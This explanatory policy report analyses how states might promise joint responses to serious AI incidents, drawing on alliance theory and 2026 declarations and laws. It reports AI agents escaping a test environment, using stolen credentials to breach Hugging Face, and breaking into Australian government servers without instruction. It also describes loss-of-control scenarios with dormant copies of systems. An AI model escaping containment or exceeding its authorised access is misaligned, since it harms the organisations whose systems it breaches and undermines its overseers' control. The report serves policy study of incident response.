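# Credible mutual commitments among states to respond to serious AI incidents

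## What would it mean for states to promise a joint response to an AI incident?

A joint-response pledge is a promise by two or more states to take specified actions together if a specified kind of AI incident occurs. Military allies have long made similar promises about war, and governments have signed treaties to help one another in nuclear accidents, epidemics and oil shortages. AI raises a similar need because AI systems cross borders easily. A company in one country may build a model, run it on computers in a second and sell it to customers in a hundred others. If the model damages a foreign power grid, that country's government may have no legal authority over the company or the computers, and so be unable to stop the damage alone.

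Whether states could bind themselves to a joint response, and whether anyone would believe them, depends a good deal on what they promise. States could easily keep a promise to phone each other, but it would be much harder to keep a promise to shut down a leading company's main product within hours on a partner's word.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or comes close to causing, large harm. The threshold for large harm is a matter of choice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This is consistent with both the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and a California law on the most advanced models. A pledge that covered only events of that size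 would exclude near misses, which may be the best warning governments get.

Misuse is when a person uses a working AI system to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools to help carry out cyberattacks.

In a malfunction, the system does harm that nobody asked for, but its operator can still switch it off. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, tried to break into a government website while doing the simple task of retrieving some data, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting.

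Loss of control is more serious. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems anymore and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". They class it as a type of malfunction. A pledge needs to treat it separately because the ordinary remedy of telling the operator to turn the system off no longer works.

An episode in July 2026 partly fit the definition. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with reduced guardrails, in what was supposed to be a highly isolated environment. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that the agent reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information it needed for its task. OpenAI was later able to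 investigate and disclose the break-in, so the episode seems to fall short of the full definition.

An incident that fails a strict definition of loss of control might meet a looser one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the term wherever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. Two governments could sign the same pledge and then disagree during an incident about whether it applied. They could also disagree about when the incident began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would make its start harder to date than that of an armed attack.

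The categories can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. Governments would then need to stop the system and could also punish the person responsible.

### What governments could do

The mildest response is to warn other states. Any state that notices an incident can do this, but the home state, which has legal authority over the company or agency that built or runs the system, will often hear first. Zhang and colleagues describe deadlines that several jurisdictions already set for developers to report: 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York for safety incidents, and two days under the European Union's code of practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules require companies to report to a regulator. A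 pledge between states would also have to require the regulator to inform foreign governments.

A warning is more useful with evidence attached. Victims have whatever traces the system left on their networks. The developer has the logs of what the system did and the details of how the model works, and if it refuses to share them, only the developer's home state is well placed to compel it.

The same goes for an order to stop the system altogether. Other governments can ban a product within their borders or pressure the company's local subsidiary, but only the home state can give an order that the developer must obey at its headquarters. Power over computing and hosting belongs to the state where the data centres are located, which may be neither the home state nor the victim.

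How much a state might have to cut off depends on the severity of the incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures against a hostile AI system into three classes. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. In the intermediate class, governments coordinate internationally to shut down parts of the network and deny the system computing power. In the most extreme, they turn off electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse. He adds that stopping the system is not enough, because copies may lie dormant on other devices and start up again once the restrictions end. Because a system can entrench itself worldwide, he expects a response to need either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", though he leaves the geopolitics aside.

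Other measures repair damage. States can send experts to a government that invites them. They can patch their own computers once they know which flaw the system exploited, but only whoever controls the model can correct it. Any state can pay compensation or contribute to a compensation fund. It is harder for a state to make a foreign company pay, and a victim that wins damages in its own courts may still need the company's home state to help collect them.

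Then there are measures against whoever is to blame. Several governments can issue a joint attribution, a shared public finding about who was responsible. ComplexDiscovery, summarising a paper on how a group of allies read the law on cyber operations, separates legal attribution, which calls for evidence and judgement, from technical forensics and from political naming and shaming. The legal options then rise in severity:

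- unfriendly but lawful acts, such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats;
- countermeasures, which must aim to make the other state comply and not to punish it;
- a plea of necessity, which is narrow and requires a grave and imminent peril;
- force in self-defence, under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter.

Lawyers developed most of this list for cases in which a state has done something wrong. If a commercial AI system escapes from a careful company, no state may have done wrong. Necessity does not depend on the other state having done wrong, so it may fit such a case better than countermeasures or self-defence, but its conditions are strict.

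### Four levels of obligation

States can promise any of these things more or less firmly, and research on alliances offers a way to sort the promises. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) is a dataset on the content of military alliance agreements that states signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the data catalogue QoG. *Allying for Peace* (Long, Nordstrom and Baek, 2007) quotes ATOP's definition of an alliance as a written agreement in which states promise to aid a partner in a military conflict, to stay neutral, to refrain from fighting one another, or to consult in a crisis.

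Two of ATOP's types apply directly to AI incidents. Adding a promise weaker than both and another between the two gives a four-level scale.

| Level | What each state promises | Typical actions | Nearest ATOP type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | To tell partners quickly that an incident has occurred | Warnings, basic technical facts | None |
| Consult | To meet and look for a common response, with no promise about the result | Joint assessment, perhaps joint attribution | Consultation |
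| Assist | To give named help, on its own territory or by invitation | Logs, experts, patches, money, shutdown orders, hosting cut-offs | None |
| Defend | To act with partners against a source that does not consent | Sanctions, countermeasures, force | Defence |

The North Atlantic Treaty contains both ATOP types in the table. Its members consult under Article 4 and defend one another under Article 5. In ATOP, a defensive obligation is a promise of active military support if someone attacks a partner's sovereignty or territory. According to QoG's *Defensive Obligation*, a promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all qualifies. "Defend" has a broader meaning in the AI scale because it also includes coercion without soldiers.

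ATOP's remaining types do not fit on the scale. An offensive obligation is a promise to fight even when nobody has attacked a partner, and a nonaggression obligation is a promise not to use force against a partner. A neutrality obligation includes a promise not to help a partner's adversary in any way, as QoG's *Neutrality Obligation* explains. States could similarly promise not to let an escaped AI system run on computers in their territory.

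Leeds, a political scientist who works on ATOP, found that in treaties from 1815 to 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely to require future consultation than to commit leaders in advance to active conflict. A proposed explanation is that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking their word, so they are careful to promise what they expect to deliver. If that holds for AI, a modest pledge may be a sign that the signatories intend to keep it.

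The scale ranks promises by their form, not by how burdensome they are to keep. A promise to "assist" may mean flying in a team of engineers for a bystander, but for the home state it may mean shutting down the products of one of its most valuable companies for a week.

### Binding treaties and political declarations

A pledge at any of the four levels can be legally binding or not. A treaty creates duties under international law, and in many countries the legislature must approve it before the country can join. If one party breaks the treaty, the injured parties may demand reparation or take countermeasures. A political declaration creates expectations but no legal duty. One example is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), in which nine governments and nine companies endorsed rapid alerts and collective responses.

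A treaty can be binding without being enforceable. The North Atlantic Treaty has no court or sanctions mechanism, as the law firm Law & More explains in *NATO Treaty*, and most decisions within NATO are political. A treaty mainly makes a promise more damaging to break. Long and colleagues argue that negotiating and ratifying an agreement sends a credible signal of a state's intentions because it uses up resources and freedom of action, and that leaders who break such a commitment can expect punishment from voters at home and reluctance from future partners abroad. There is some evidence of this in public opinion. According to the University of Georgia's *Defense treaties affect support of military action*, Americans are more willing to back military action for a country with which the United States has a defence treaty, and they cite a moral obligation to keep promises. It is unclear whether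 voters would feel the same about a promise to switch off a data centre.

The usual warning about non-binding promises is the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. White & Case's *Ukraine Security Guarantees Policy Planning Paper* (2026) describes the assurances of joint consultation as ambiguous, not legally binding, and ineffectual once Russia had violated Ukraine's territory in 2014 and 2022. The case is less clear-cut than it looks, because even a binding version of this promise would have required the states only to consult.

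### Response and prevention

Most work on AI safety, and much of the law that Zhang and colleagues review, aims to prevent incidents. In their analogy, preventive rules are like fire-resistant building codes, and measures that limit losses once an incident has begun are like fire escapes. China's emergency law covers both. Its four phases are prevention, monitoring and early warning, rescue, and rebuilding. A joint-response pledge belongs mainly to the later phases, although its alerts fall under the second.

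A response pledge is harder to trust than a preventive rule because compliance is harder to check. A preventive rule applies all the time, so an inspector can check this month whether a developer tested its model. A response pledge applies only after something goes wrong. A government can seem loyal for ten years, but its partners won't learn whether it meant to act until they need it to. Joint exercises and standing contact points can show that a state is able to respond, but they are much weaker evidence that it will choose to.

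### When the danger comes from a partner

With AI, the danger may come from a company in an allied country, whereas in a traditional alliance an outside enemy attacks one member and the others come to help. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government server in 2026 and wrote files to it, and Australia began a forensic investigation. OpenAI is an American company, and the United States is Australia's main military ally.

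The home state is the partner whose help matters most, but it also has the most reasons to hold back. If it stops the system, one of its leading companies may lose money and a lead over foreign rivals. Handing over logs may expose trade secrets, or military ones if a government agency runs the system. A prompt admission invites claims for damages. The other partners cannot easily make up for a home state that hesitates, because they can send experts but cannot order the developer to stop.

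Sometimes there is no single home state to turn to. A company in one country may have built the model while a company in another runs it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model will not remove the copies others already have.

States have sometimes allied with a rival to keep the peace with it, a practice Long and colleagues describe as "tethering". They cite the Triple Alliance, which joined Austria and Italy with Germany partly for that purpose. Across pairs of allies from 1815 to 2001, they found that promises of nonaggression were associated with longer peace between the partners, though alliances that set up permanent organisations were associated with shorter peace. An AI pledge would require governments to restrain private companies rather than their own armies, as nonaggression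 promises did, and a company that has lost control of its AI may be unable to obey.

Alliance research has terms for the problems discussed below. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Abandonment is a partner's failure to give promised help, as when a home state lets its company's system keep running. Entrapment occurs when a commitment draws a state into a costly action that serves a partner's interest but not its own, such as sanctions over an incident that did not affect it. Burden-sharing is how partners divide the cost of preparing and carrying out a joint response, which for AI includes the income a company loses while its system is off.

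## What have states promised so far, and what happened in the first cross-border incidents?

Governments issued two joint declarations on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make companies report serious incidents. None of these declarations or laws requires one country to help another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research models broke into other organisations' computers, including the Australian government's. The Australian case gives a rough idea of how much a joint-response pledge would have helped a victim.

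### The Paris Declaration

The closest states have come to a joint-response pledge is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the list on Government.nl also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, where most leading developers are based, are on neither list, and neither is Australia.

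Several American companies signed although the US government did not. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google. OpenAI has therefore accepted expectations about sharing information that the US government has not.

The third of the three commitments concerns incidents. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential for preventing risks from cascading and for formulating "collective responses to emerging threats". They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and of governments and companies sharing timely information with one another about serious cyber incidents and "AI control incidents". They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

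The signatories recognised that exploring a mechanism would be worthwhile, but did not promise to explore or create one. The declaration sets no deadline for alerts, names no office to receive them and does not define a serious incident. It lists "collective responses" as a purpose of the alerts without specifying what anyone would do. On the four-level scale, the declaration is a statement of intent at the level of "notify". It doesn't reach "consult" because no state has a duty to meet another after an incident.

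In the same passage, governments make one firm commitment, to offer whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns. Elsewhere in the declaration, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A shutdown would be one of the most useful forms of help in an emergency, but no government promises in the declaration to order one when a partner asks.

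### The Call for Control

Seven weeks earlier, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and, this time, Australia. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain, France and Japan later signed in Paris. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists.

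The Call is mostly a set of requests. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model. They ask governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

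That last idea resembles a duty to consult, except that states would meet once a model became powerful enough, whether or not it had done any harm. The institution doesn't exist, and the signatories did not agree to meet in the meantime.

### Reporting laws

The binding rules are domestic, or in Europe's case regional, and they apply to companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not cover the 2026 incidents.

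A report under these laws can easily go no further than the regulator. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Office works for 27 states, though a victim outside the EU has no similar claim on the office.

Another limit is what counts as an incident. California's loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury, so it would probably exclude an AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's server but hurts nobody.

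| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it provides on incidents | Level of promise between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration | Political declaration, open to new signatories | Rapid alerts, shared information, perhaps a mechanism | Notify, as an aim |
| Call for Control | Political declaration, open to new signatories | Shared reporting, perhaps an institution | Notify, as a request |
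| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Companies report to the AI Office | None towards states outside the EU |
| California law | In force | Companies report to a state office | None |
| New York law | Starts January 2027 | Companies report to the state | None |

Allied agencies cooperate on AI risks without any such promise. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* covers joint advice from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies urged organisations to cut unnecessary access to their systems, patch faster, deal with old technology and rehearse their response plans. The advice doesn't commit any of the five governments to act when another is in trouble.

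### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It also ran a statistics website where anyone could download totals for medical benefits, medicines and immunisations without logging in, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal research agent to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public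 and non-public data. This happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same about privacy in his *Press conference* (2026), but warned that investigations were continuing. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Marles compared the break-in to climbing a fence that was not very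 high, but he was worried that the agent had done it without being asked.

Early accounts differed on whether the agent had written anything to the server. Albanese said it had written files. OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Novaknown concluded at the time that the claim about writing files was the least well supported part of the story. Journalists later obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which settles much of the question because it shows that the company had reported the test file from the start. It is less clear whether the agent wrote anything else.

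The word "hack" was also disputed. Novaknown objected that the portal existed to give out data, and that the government had not identified the non-public files or said whether any access control protected them. That is a fair criticism of the government's explanation, but the email describes a model that made the server carry out its instructions without a private account or password, which goes well beyond downloading a table.

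In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) also report breaches at two state bodies, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. No outside rule set what OpenAI had to report, so the company applied its own standard for disclosure. It decided that its model's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet that standard because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But according to the timeline in Information Age, the agent tried to reach non-public data there.

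### Fourteen weeks from break-in to announcement

Albanese told the public about the break-in on 24 September, Australian time, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI's slowness in telling the government accounts for less than a third of that delay, though it drew much of the criticism.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
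| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI; Services Australia, once it read its email; and the Australian Signals Directorate, from 15 September |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI and senior levels of the Australian government |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August at the latest, so some staff may have known earlier. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Services Australia had not noticed the incident, and Albanese said an inquiry would look at why the security agencies had missed it.

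OpenAI then waited four weeks. According to Smalley and Greig, the company said it wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

OpenAI had contacts in the Australian government. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles on 1 September and that its head of global policy met senior officials on 14 September. Neither seems to have mentioned the break-in. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed several other incidents, but not this one.

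The warning went to a public inbox for tips about security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, heard of the incident the same day. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The Call for Control, which includes a request for shared reporting of serious incidents, appeared about two days later with Albanese's name on it.

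Even then, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia (ABC News). The agency could examine its own server and had help from the intelligence services, but it still needed the developer's account of the agent's actions.

### How Australia reacted

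The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Albanese complained to Altman directly and told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He also said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges.

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties was already looking into AI. In October it wrote to Albanese recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models before being allowed to train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would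 support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

The government's own investigation is the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C wrote it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had left the email unread. The review nonetheless criticises both the government and the company.

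The reviewers found that OpenAI's engagement had been constructive since it first made contact, but that the timing and method of its disclosure were inadequate. They concluded that the government's cyber incident procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit a case like this one. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. The reviewers expected more incidents and wanted the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator to share information with each other faster.

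The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Those on disclosure are aimed at companies. One is to "consider" requiring them to report AI safety incidents by a deadline, including misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended). Another is to explore ways to encourage companies to report incidents and near misses promptly, such as legal protections like those that already limit how officials may use information a company volunteers about a cyber incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) also describes a recommendation to explore a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

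The commitments were looser than some coverage suggested. The recommendation was only to consider requiring AI companies to report hacks, but *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Australia would require it. Albanese did announce a new regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

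A government might gain leverage over AI companies based elsewhere by attracting their investment. The reviewers advised Australia to keep encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in the country, "to maximise leverage" over them. A company with data centres and staff in Australia has something to lose there. But this leverage takes years to build, and a government that has worked hard to attract an investment may hesitate to threaten it.

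Tougher rules could also strain relations with Washington. Australia has already angered the Trump administration by banning social media for under-16s and imposing levies on platforms that carry news, according to the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the United Nations, thought Australia could lead other countries in a campaign for better guardrails, but wondered how the US would respond. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, doubted that the government expected a backlash, but thought that if it did, it had decided public concern at home favoured acting anyway.

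### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, was the one to make it public. OpenAI did not confirm its models' role until five days later, according to Smalley and Greig. The case is less clearly cross-border than the Australian one because Hugging Face is a French-American company headquartered in New York.

In September, the Dutch senator Nicolaï put written questions to his government about OpenAI's models breaking out of their test limits and compromising other organisations' systems (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). He asked which Dutch and European bodies had the power to detect, investigate and limit a threat from a private company's autonomous system with no hostile person or state behind it. He also asked who could end such a threat immediately if necessary, and under which law. Dutch intelligence and security agencies had judged in December 2024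 that AI taking control from people was not yet a threat to national security, and he asked whether they still thought so.

Other developers have had similar incidents. In July Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named. Google's models hacked other companies in May. Hashim reports that Google discovered this in July but did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal published the story in September. If victims do not know they have been attacked, a pledge to help only at a victim's request will often take effect too late.

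### What a pledge between Australia and the United States would have changed

The two countries are already allies under the ANZUS Treaty of 1951. The treaty requires them to consult if either believes that the security of one of them is threatened in the Pacific, and each to act to meet the common danger if there is an armed attack there. In 2011 they also agreed to consult over a cyberattack that threatened either country's security. A research agent reading files on a statistics server falls far below these thresholds. A separate AI pledge could have set a lower one.

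A promise to notify would have helped only if the US government had information to pass on. OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the break-in for the first 55 days, and a promise between governments could not have shortened that period by itself. After 12 August, a promise could have made a difference if American law had also required OpenAI to report the incident to the US government. If the company had had 72 hours to report, the deadline Australian law already sets for firms that suffer an intrusion, and US officials had passed the report on at once, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

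The pledge would also have provided a staffed contact point on each side to send and receive the message, so the Prime Minister's office might have found out roughly five weeks sooner. The main practical benefit would have been an earlier fix for the flaw in the portal. The agent had finished with the portal in June, but anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until Australia learned of it.

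The gain from a promise to consult is smaller and less certain. Twelve days passed between OpenAI's email and its first technical briefing for officials. A duty to hold a joint assessment within, say, two days of an alert would have shortened that wait, provided the US government could bring the company to the meeting. The governments might also have disagreed about whether the incident was serious enough to discuss. Albanese called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy, and it fell far below any threshold for an AI catastrophe. A pledge would have guaranteed a meeting only if it covered near misses.

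A promise to assist would probably have changed little, because OpenAI was willing to help and the agent was no longer active. The company described the flaw, offered supporting evidence and eventually briefed officials. The promise would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to hand over its logs, or if the agent had still been active and the company had wanted to keep it running. In those cases, only the US government could have compelled OpenAI to cooperate. The Medicare case does not show whether it would have done so, because helping Australia would have required little of it.

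The pledge might, however, have led to an earlier search. Once the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, Australia could have invoked the pledge to ask whether OpenAI's models had also entered Australian systems. OpenAI began its own search, but it set the pace and decided which findings to disclose.

A promise to "defend" would have added nothing, because there was no attacker to deter or punish. The trouble came from a cooperative company in the partner's own territory. American sanctions or countermeasures would have made no sense when an ordinary legal order could reach OpenAI. If Australia had wanted to punish the company against Washington's wishes, a promise of mutual defence would not have helped, because Australia would have been asking the United States to support a punishment it opposed.

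## What makes a promise of help believable?

A government can easily sign a joint-response pledge and later find it very hard to keep. If the United States promised to suspend any American AI model that was damaging a partner's hospitals, the promise would require almost nothing of it until an incident happened. Officials would then have to choose between the partner and one of their country's most valuable companies, and no court could make them choose the partner. Because the partner can foresee this commitment problem when it signs, it may not rely on the promise, even if both governments would be better off with a reliable one.

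Leaders keep investing time and effort in written alliances. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) describes this as a reason to doubt some scholars' conclusion that treaties do not bind a state once its interests change. Most allies have also honoured their promises when war came. Either breaking such promises has consequences that states want to avoid, or states mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

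### When a state keeps its word

A state that weighs costs against benefits will keep a promise of help if

B + R ≥ C

B is the promiser's gain from responding, such as protecting its own citizens from the same faulty model. R is its loss from breaking its word. C is the loss from responding, such as a company's lost income. Any unit works, as long as all three use the same one.

A home state with B = 6, R = 2 and C = 10 defaults, because keeping the promise is worth 8 and costs 10. It would comply if default became costly enough or if preparation lowered the cost of responding enough.

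| Situation | B | R | C | B + R | Does the state respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pledge | 6 | 2 | 10 | 8 | No |
| Pledge that is costly to break | 6 | 5 | 10 | 11 | Yes |
| Response prepared in advance | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Strong interest of its own | 11 | 0 | 10 | 11 | Yes, even without a pledge |

In the last row, the pledge is perfectly reliable but makes no difference. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* (Tomz, Weeks and Bansak, 2023) distinguishes how likely a country is to defend an ally from how much the alliance adds to that likelihood. An escaped AI system that endangered everyone, including people in its home state, might push B above C, so that the home state would act without any promise. A pledge matters most in a lesser incident, when a profitable system is harming foreigners and people at home hardly notice.

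Partners can only guess at these numbers. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck compare an ally to a borrower, since a lender cannot observe whether a borrower intends to repay. Suppose a partner puts B + R at 8 but thinks C could be anything from 5 to 15, with every value equally likely. It would then put the chance of getting help at 30 per cent. Raising R by 3 would lift the chance to 60 per cent, as would preparations that cut C by 3. The partner may find the preparations easier to believe, because it can inspect a response team but has to guess how much a government would mind damage to its reputation.

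A promise that was credible when states signed it may not be credible three years later, because shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as banks and hospitals build it into their daily work.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to back out. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect it to fight. Governments can rarely bind themselves so completely, since they can usually repeal a law or leave a treaty.

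Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by spending money beforehand, for example on mobilising troops.

Tying hands raises R. Sunk costs do not enter the inequality, because the money is gone whether or not the state keeps its word, but they are useful as a signal. A government that cared little about its partner would probably not spend much preparing to help it, so the spending suggests that B is high. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) applies the same distinction to institutions, which may commit states to a course of action or merely signal their intentions.

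A prepaid fund is the closest AI counterpart to a sunk cost, but its effect depends on its rules. If the fund compensates victims, they can be paid without a new vote in each country, but the payments do not help stop a system that is still running. If it compensates the developer for income lost during an ordered shutdown, it lowers C for the home state, which is probably more useful in an emergency. A deposit that the home state forfeits by refusing to help would raise R, but somebody would have to rule that it had refused.

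Experiments on sunk costs give mixed results. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes one by the political scientist Kai Quek, in which participants with more resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but the people receiving the signal did not find the threats more credible. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of signal: costs that a state pays in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In his tests, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A small, symbolic AI fund would therefore probably persuade few partners. Backup computing for hospitals might be a better purchase, because it is expensive to keep idle but the home state would recover some of the expense if it had to shut a model down.

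### Preparing to help

Preparation can also make help easier to give or more effective, which is one reason to write an alliance down before a war. In 1994, the political scientist James Morrow modeled a crisis in which one state threatens another and a third has an interest in resisting the threat. In the model, the two defenders can form an alliance beforehand, which improves their ability to fight together but burdens them in peacetime. Joint planning can therefore both signal an intention to help and make helping easier.

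For AI, the equivalent is a joint response team with shared tools. Engineers from several governments could agree on a format for logs, set up a secure channel to send them and practise isolating one customer's account or one version of a model. This would work well for promises of warnings and technical help, where much of the difficulty comes from confusion and delay, as with OpenAI's unread email to Australia.

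Preparation would do less for a promise to shut a system down, because the company still loses its income during the shutdown, however well the engineers have rehearsed. The exception is a tool that lets officials suspend only the function causing damage and leave the rest of the product running. C may then fall from 10 to 7 or lower.

A state may also break a promise that its leaders want to keep. Kimball and Alatassi call this involuntary defection, and trace it to a lack of resources or of support from people at home who can block the decision. They give the example of treaty ratification, where a president can negotiate an agreement that the Senate then refuses to approve. An AI pledge could fail because the government has no legal power to suspend a private company's model. Raising R would not help, since the officials are already willing to act but unable to.

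A legislature could give officials standing powers to issue suspension orders and share logs with foreign governments, so that they would not need a new law in the middle of an incident. But these powers would not oblige officials to act, and they could still decide to protect the company involved.

A stricter law could make a suspension start automatically when a partner invoked the pledge, and continue for two days unless the government lifted it. Ministers who wanted to default would then have to make a visible decision instead of doing nothing. This is about as close as a government could come to giving up its option to default. The law would be credible only if partners trusted one another not to invoke the pledge lightly, and legislators might refuse to pass it because it depends on that trust.

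### Would voters punish a broken promise?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat or promise. Fearon's standard example is President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962. According to this argument, Kennedy's public commitment made retreat politically damaging, so the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev should have concluded that Kennedy meant it. The AI counterpart is a public pledge by a head of government.

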